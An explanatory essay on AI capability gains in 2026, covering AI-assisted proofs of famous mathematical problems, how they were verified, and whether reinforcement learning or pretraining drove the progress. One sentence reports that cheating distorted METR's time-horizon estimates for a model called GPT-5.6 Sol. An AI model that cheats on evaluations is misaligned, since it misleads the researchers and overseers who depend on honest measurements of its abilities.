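ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability, which is working out the rules of small interactive puzzles by trying things, without instructions. People can solve all of the puzzles. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. These scores use the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Progress has been very fast, but even a perfect score would only match people.

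Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a model has surpassed the best humans, because specialists have worked on them for years. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model.

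The next was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, credits an internal system with a proof that it can. According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), OpenAI's agents reached the proposed solution in 88 hours.

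On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Reports of the number of results range from 377 in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* to 706 in Understanding AI, perhaps because some results came with more than one manuscript. Three more claims followed on 26 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

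A list of successes doesn't give a success rate. If a laboratory tries thousands of open problems and solves a few hundred, its model may be much better than people at some kinds of problem and worse at others. OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel recommended publishing information on how tasks were selected, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this doubt because people had named it as a test long before, as the newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Before the proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

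Two facts complicate the comparison with humans. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof without AI, in a manuscript of about 900 pages, but by his account it still had problems when Alpöge published. Alpöge is also a strong number theorist who took part in the work, so a model and a specialist together beat the other specialists. Human help is less of a complication for OpenAI's October release, since Quanta Magazine reports that almost all of its results came from a simple prompt.

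### Who checked the proofs

When a proof is written in Lean, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, they did this unusually thoroughly. Alpöge's proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release, describes how volunteers checked it:

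- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same one.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical output.
- Several proof checkers, some in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.
- The checkers ran on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them.

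Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November a team at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it also passed his checks.

The other results have had less scrutiny. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to the paper published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the published proof has not been formally checked, and nobody has explained the one that Lean verified.

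Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared.

One of the claims of 26 October concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory is sound. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that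 the physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet published.

Most of the October manuscripts had received less checking than this when they came out. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. A summary attached to Roberts's article, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, says some papers were later corrected or withdrawn, but the newspaper labels the summary as AI-generated.

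### New methods or skilled use of old ones?

The proof that experts have studied most closely is of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, from the October release. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the zeta function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, requiring only that no zeros have a real part above some fixed boundary below 1. One OpenAI manuscript puts the boundary at 7/8 and another at 11/12, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed the 11/12 proof was correct.

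Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) explains. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that people had toyed with many of its ingredients but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

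The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but faced no obvious obstacle. He said ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. He believes the mass gap offers no such starting point and guesses that a solution is a long way off. On this reading, the model supplied an enormous amount of expert labour rather than a new idea.

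But a strategy can be new to experts without using new concepts. Every professional Go player knew what a shoulder hit was. In Move 37, AlphaGo played one in a position where experts would not have, and it was right. A proof that combines known techniques in a way specialists had missed can therefore also count as a strategy that experts did not have. The quasi-Riemann proof may well be an example.

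OpenAI's claim to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also from 26 October, would be a more striking case because most computer scientists assumed that the hypothesis was true. Under the hypothesis, the time that any algorithm needs to solve some basic logic puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI published an algorithm that it says is faster, along with a Lean proof. The group that agreed to verify and explain it includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999.

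Alpöge's four-page announcement, quoted at length by thezvi, contains a clue to the main idea behind the Riemann proof. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which, roughly speaking, polynomials replace whole numbers. One argument, by Stepanov, uses repeated roots. The polynomial (x − 2)³ has the root 2 three times, and differentiating it reveals the repetition. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in this way, so the method had no obvious equivalent for ordinary primes.

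Alpöge had seen a substitute work in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which mimics repetition. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X, or 100 steps when X is 10,000. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

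Outside mathematicians have not yet settled how original the proof is. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Keating says that at first glance it uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years.

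The proof is also very hard to learn from. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with help from three AI models. His second draft, 265 pages long, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others but proves none of them outright.

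Professional Go players could replay AlphaGo's games the next day and try its moves, but mathematicians first have to extract the strategy from the code, so evidence that they have adopted it will probably take months or years to appear. The shortened proof is encouraging because it shows that much of the original was unnecessary.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the November proof might be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. The difference between the two comparisons matters here, although Buckmaster and Yates may not have intended it. Deep Blue beat the world champion by calculating further ahead, while AlphaGo also changed how people play.

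### A leap or a steeper trend?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

The pace has been roughly steady since September 2024. Using data up to 1 September 2026, just before Astra's release, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year over that period. Extending that rate from o1's score gives about 167 for September 2026, which is what Astra scored. Measured from GPT-5 in August 2025, the rise is about 16 points a year. By this measure, the pace changed once, in 2024, and did not jump again in 2026.

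Even steady progress can produce a jump like the rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath when a test's problems are all about equally hard. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is its ability and d is the problem's difficulty. When a is 3 points below d, the model solves about 5% of the problems. If a then rises by half a point every month, the score is 50% after six months and 95% after twelve. The score jumps because ability passes the test's difficulty, although ability rises at the same rate all year.

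The same reasoning may apply to open problems. A model slightly worse than the specialists solves none of the problems they have failed on, but a slightly better one may solve many within weeks. A burst of discoveries can therefore come from steady improvement as well as from a sudden jump in ability.

Forecasters did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. About a month before it came, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that one might come in 2050. The forecast on the site Metaculus was the 2040s in July and about 2035 a week before the announcement. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year. These errors show that people misjudged how close the models were, which is weaker evidence of a leap than a break in a measured trend would be. Many Metaculus forecasters also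 don't keep their forecasts up to date, as thezvi notes.

The index covers only models that Epoch AI can test, and the October and November proofs came from unreleased ones. It also might not show an acceleration among the leading models, because a benchmark that they have all nearly solved can no longer distinguish between them. METR's time horizons can't settle the question either, because cheating distorted its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the available measurements, "a steeper trend" describes general ability better than "a leap". Research mathematics is the one field where "leap" may be the right word.

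### Chess, curves and research papers

Language models' chess results fit poorly with claims of broad progress, and they are easy to check in a game that AlphaZero mastered in hours. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that the best model on ChessBench, a test of how well language models play, had a rating of 1149 in July 2026. That is about the level of a casual player, while strong grandmasters rate above 2,500. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, forfeited up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move. Giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%, so a large part of the difficulty is keeping track of the board.

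This evidence is secondhand, from a blog post whose summary Claude wrote, and it predates GPT-6 Astra. ChessBench ratings may also not match human ratings exactly, but these details can't explain a gap of more than a thousand points. Chess has little commercial value for a laboratory, and the models might improve quickly if developers trained them on it. But that skill would come from training on chess, since reinforcement learning on mathematics and code evidently did not produce it.

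AI's results are uneven even within mathematics. On 19 November, the day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine said that a race to find elliptic curves of unusually high rank showed AI's current limits. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions are among numbers that can be written as fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

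Research that requires judgement seems to be harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on rival answers to their own questions. The models were also weaker than those that produced the autumn's proofs. Still, the results are what we would expect if agents were better at work that can be easily checked. Code either runs or fails, but a good paper also needs a worthwhile experiment and a sensible reading of the results.

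Observers disagree about how far the mathematical ability will extend to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, argued after the Riemann proof that the methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. Understanding AI considers it possible that the ability to solve the hardest mathematics doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as coding, so that the same models would still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's view corresponds to the medium form of the leap. The results in chess suggest that a model needs practice in each field to reach that form, but they don't show how quickly it could learn.

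### How much of this was reinforcement learning?

At least four factors other than reinforcement learning could explain the results of the 2026 models: larger or better pretraining, more inference, better tools, and help from people. Outsiders can see some effect from each.

The ARC-AGI-3 results depend partly on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software and how it used the model. Reporting only the higher score next to March's 0.5% would wrongly suggest that the whole gain came from training.

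Inference mattered in the Navier–Stokes case, where agents worked for 88 hours. A proof checker also helps, because a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and keep the few that pass. This resembles AlphaGo's search more than its training. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the models also had help from people, most visibly in the Riemann proof, for which Alpöge chose the approach and made repeated attempts with Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover together what neither could alone.

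Even a laboratory with full access to its models could not simply divide the credit. Suppose it tested four versions of a model on the same open problems, with equal time and tools, and got these invented results:

| | Little RL | Much RL |
|---|---|---|
| Older pretraining | 1% | 4% |
| Newer pretraining | 5% | 40% |

RL added 3 points to the older model and 35 to the newer one. Pretraining added 4 points with little RL and 36 with a lot of RL. The total gain is 39 points, and RL's share of it is 35 points if pretraining is counted first but 3 if RL is counted first. Such interactions are likely in practice, since models with more pretraining gained more from each increase in RL compute in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues.

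Published results rarely cover even two of the four cells. Laboratories normally report the finished system's score, and the strongest evidence comes from models that the public can't use. Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, and OpenAI used internal models. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the series of OpenAI models that reportedly shared one pretrained model, but those models differed in too many ways besides RL.

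Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. This weakly suggests that RL on reasoning did not cause the whole acceleration, but a date estimated from scattered releases could easily be off by several months.

Without data, commentators explain the results with whatever theory they already hold. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, attributes GPT-6's success on Millennium Problems to "just scale", without saying what was scaled. That could mean more pretraining, more RL or more inference, and only more RL would support the comparison with AlphaZero.

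The same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to apply the criterion of continued gains without new human data, because they would need to know which problems, proofs and expert gradings a laboratory added between one model and the next. The finished proofs do rely heavily on published mathematics. Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the Riemann proof uses, and the Yang–Mills proof starts from Balaban's papers. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, rediscovered the standard corner sequences of Go on its own.

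## Which observations would favour each view?

Optimists and skeptics both expect language models to keep improving, so further improvement can't settle the dispute. Optimists expect scaled-up RL to produce abilities that pretraining did not supply, and many expect those abilities to extend to most kinds of work. Skeptics expect RL mainly to make models reliable at what pretraining already taught them, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answers, and at a rising price.

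### The predictions side by side

| Observation | Optimists expect | Skeptics expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More RL, with answers of the same length | Scores keep rising | Small gains, because most of the benefit comes from longer answers | Favours skeptics: 6 of 34 points in one comparison |
| Much more RL on an unchanged pretrained model | New abilities keep appearing | Gains shrink until a better pretrained model arrives | Favours optimists for 2023–2025, unclear for 2026 |
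| Solving problems that the pretrained model fails in thousands of attempts | Common, and more so with longer training | Rare | Favours skeptics in mathematics, optimists in agent tasks (with few attempts) |
| Progress in fields without a checker, after training only in fields with one | Large and lasting | Small, or early and soon over | An early gain in chat that more training did not extend |
| Training on tasks that models write themselves | Gains continue as long as compute grows | Gains stop when ideas run out or answer keys go wrong | Short-run gains only |
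| Methods that human experts adopt | Experts use them in their own work | Experts accept the results but learn little from them | Experts accept several proofs; too early for methods |
| A system trained without human data, such as Ineffable Intelligence's | Silver expects it to go beyond language models; others make no prediction | It succeeds only in games and simulations | No published results |

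A developer could test for gains at a fixed answer length by capping every answer at 2,000 tokens and comparing versions of a model trained with different amounts of RL. Epoch AI thinks RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and not by fitting much more reasoning into a single pass through the network, the computation that produces one token. Models are getting better at problems they have to solve in one pass, but Epoch AI doesn't attribute this to RL. A clear gain at a fixed length would therefore be strong evidence for the optimists. The lack of a gain would be weaker evidence against them, because AlphaGo Zero also fell short of the best humans when it couldn't search.

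The result of the large-k test, which gives the pretrained model many attempts at each problem, depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL raised success within 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Pretraining usually covers mathematics and ordinary programming well, which may explain why earlier studies seemed to conflict.

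*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the pretrained model solved all 29. Skeptics can fairly cite this result, but an optimist who accepts the two conditions would also have predicted it, because pretraining text is full of school mathematics. Repeating the experiment in a field that pretraining barely covers, such as a programming language invented for the test, would better distinguish the two views.

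Some skeptics rely on a mathematical argument instead. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof by Davis and Recht that a family of RL algorithms can't make progress if the pretrained model can't generate any correct answer. But a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it can generate any answer. The practical question is how rare a correct answer can be before RL fails to find it. Researchers should therefore fix the number of attempts before running the test, since a critic can always ask for more.

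Progress in fields where no program can check the answers is hard to interpret unless the developer reveals what the model was trained on. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a historian who used GPT-6 Astra to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. No program can check that attribution, but pretraining covers a great deal of art history, and laboratories also train models with rubrics and human preferences. The case is therefore not evidence that skill spread from training on mathematics or code.

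The optimists disagree about the last prediction in the table and the one about self-written tasks. Sutton, for instance, should side with the skeptics on self-written tasks because he objects to synthetic data. If Ineffable Intelligence succeeded without human data, it would vindicate AlphaZero's method and weaken the case for building on language models. Its failure would not count against Epoch AI's forecast, which assumes a pretrained model.

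### Would experts use the machine's ideas?

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time on standard hardware, is a quick way to watch for adoption. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six AI models to improve on an already fast version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run.

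GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. He praised one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5.

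This falls short of Move 37, though the leading models have improved since. The contest is a useful test because its record will show whether human competitors keep using the models' ideas and build on them. The record can't show whether an idea came from RL or pretraining, so even wide adoption would support only part of the optimists' case.

### Evidence that fits both views

High benchmark scores are the most familiar evidence for a leap, but they can have causes other than RL. One is leaked test problems. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on a 100-problem test without having seen them, but 30 of the problems were in its training text. It gets those 30 right and 42 of the other 70, so it scores 72 with no gain in skill. Longer inference also raises scores, as OpenAI's charts for o1 showed.

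Better pretraining was the hardest of the three for outsiders to see until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40%.

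Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is good evidence for the optimists, although post-training included more than RL.

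Pretraining also improved quickly in 2026, so the year's mathematical results could have come from either pretraining or RL. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. He describes RL as one of several ways to elicit abilities that pretraining has already created. This is close to the skeptics' account of RL, although he expects rapid progress.

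thezvi replies that lower perplexity and better mathematics may have arrived together because everything was improving at once. The measurements have weaknesses too. They come from a small held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, OpenAI has changed how it splits text into tokens, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning adds a great deal of ability without lowering perplexity at all.

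Microsoft's response offers a possible test. Microsoft measured its pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the result for the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two companies' finished models differed greatly when they wrote answers of the same length, the most likely reason would be training after pretraining, though two models that predict OpenAI's code equally well may have learned different amounts of mathematics.

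METR's time horizons are no better at separating the views:

- The estimates are noisy. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12.
- The graph doesn't show how the improvements came about, as the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects. He credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters.
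- Every task has an automatic score, which Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers a reason to doubt what the horizons reveal about real work. They can't show whether skill spreads to fields without a checker.

Even a sudden break from the earlier trend would not show what caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Epoch AI's index shows a steady pace, but it covers only public models. The unreleased models rule out the argument that the pace had hardly changed, though a reader who saw only the public ones could make it, as thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI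 in 2027*.

METR estimates that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI could have helped improve pretraining, RL or both. METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement.

### Updating a belief by odds

Bayes' rule shows how much one observation should change a belief:

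new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the optimists are right) / (its probability if the skeptics are right).

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a reader gives the optimists a one-in-three chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 2. A laboratory then gives the pretrained version of its best model 10,000 attempts at each of 100 new problems. The RL-trained version solves at least 20 problems that the pretrained version never solved. The reader had judged this outcome 60% likely if the optimists are right and 15% likely if the skeptics are. The outcome is four times as likely under the optimists' view, so the odds become 2 to 1, and the optimists' chance rises from 33% to 67%.

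If the RL-trained version had solved fewer than 20, the ratio would be 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47. The odds would fall to 0.24, and the chance that the optimists are right would fall to 19%. The test is worth running because either result would change the reader's estimate considerably.

Now suppose a model sets a record on a well-known benchmark. Skeptics also expect records, from better pretraining and longer inference, so the reader puts the probability of a record at 95% if the optimists are right and 90% if the skeptics are. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, which raises the probability that the optimists are right from 33.3% to 34.5%.

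Ten such records would raise it to 46% if they were independent. But successive records often have the same causes, so the second adds little if the reader already allowed for those causes after the first. Someone who counts records can therefore become confident without learning much about RL.

If laboratories publish only successful tests, a published success is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, and a long period without published results is mild evidence for the skeptics' view.

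### Forecasts and stated conditions

There seems to be no well-known bet or forecasting question on whether RL itself will produce an AlphaZero-style leap. Few people on either side have said what would change their minds, though some have made claims that come close to doing so.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months. He says he doesn't know what the abilities will be, which makes his forecast hard to disprove. The forecast would be a better test of the dispute if OpenAI also reported how much RL each model had received. New abilities that appeared at 0.70 with no extra RL would favour the skeptics' account of where ability comes from.

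Marcus thinks the missing data are results at 95% or 99% success instead of METR's usual 50%. He doesn't promise to change his mind if those curves also rise. Rising curves would address his complaint about reliability, but not his question about how the gains came about.

Silver's standard for superintelligence is much higher and includes discovering new sciences and forms of government. A system could meet the last condition in the table and still fall far short of that standard. He gives no date for reaching it.

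The LessWrong essay *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* makes a claim that is easier to test, that RL on real events could produce a superhuman forecaster. Good forecasts often earn bad rewards by chance, but the essay argues that these errors average out over enough examples, as they do in pretraining, where a model is penalised for a good prediction when the next word is a typo.

A natural threshold is the accuracy of Polymarket's prices on questions the model has not seen. The model in Turtel and colleagues' *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* fell well short of it, although its simulated bets returned more than 10%. Making a profit is easier than matching the market's accuracy. For example, if an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50% and the model predicts 75%, the model's forecast is worse than the market's, but a bet on the event at the market price returns 20%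 on average.

Numerical forecasts can be checked against results. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi recalls, while METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic's overall pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Forecasters could make similarly testable predictions about RL by stating how many problems in a named set an RL-trained model will solve that its pretrained version can't, given a fixed number of attempts.

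### Who can run the tests

Outsiders can run several of the tests on open models whose developers release both the pretrained and the RL-trained version. These include the comparisons at a fixed answer length and at large k, and the experiments with self-written tasks. The computing is affordable for a model of modest size, since 10,000 attempts at each of 100 problems would cost $10,000 at 10,000 tokens per attempt and an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Anyone can also track which methods experts adopt, or score a model's forecasts against a market.

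Only the laboratories have the data needed to test these views on the strongest models. Outsiders would need the pretrained versions, the amount of RL compute, and a list of the fields and tasks used in training. Without that list, nobody can tell whether a model's skill in a field where answers can't be checked came from training in other fields.

Evaluators with inside access are a partial solution. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae. But Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust a judgement that METR itself found difficult.

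Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. thezvi suggests rules on what a company can publish after a stock-market listing may also keep Anthropic from releasing perplexity figures before 14 December.

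OpenAI and Microsoft have shown that companies can publish such figures. A laboratory could go further by reporting how many new problems a single model solves before and after RL as the number of attempts grows. This would be the most direct evidence yet on what RL adds to a frontier model, and it would probably reveal much less about the laboratory's methods than the material Anthropic withheld.
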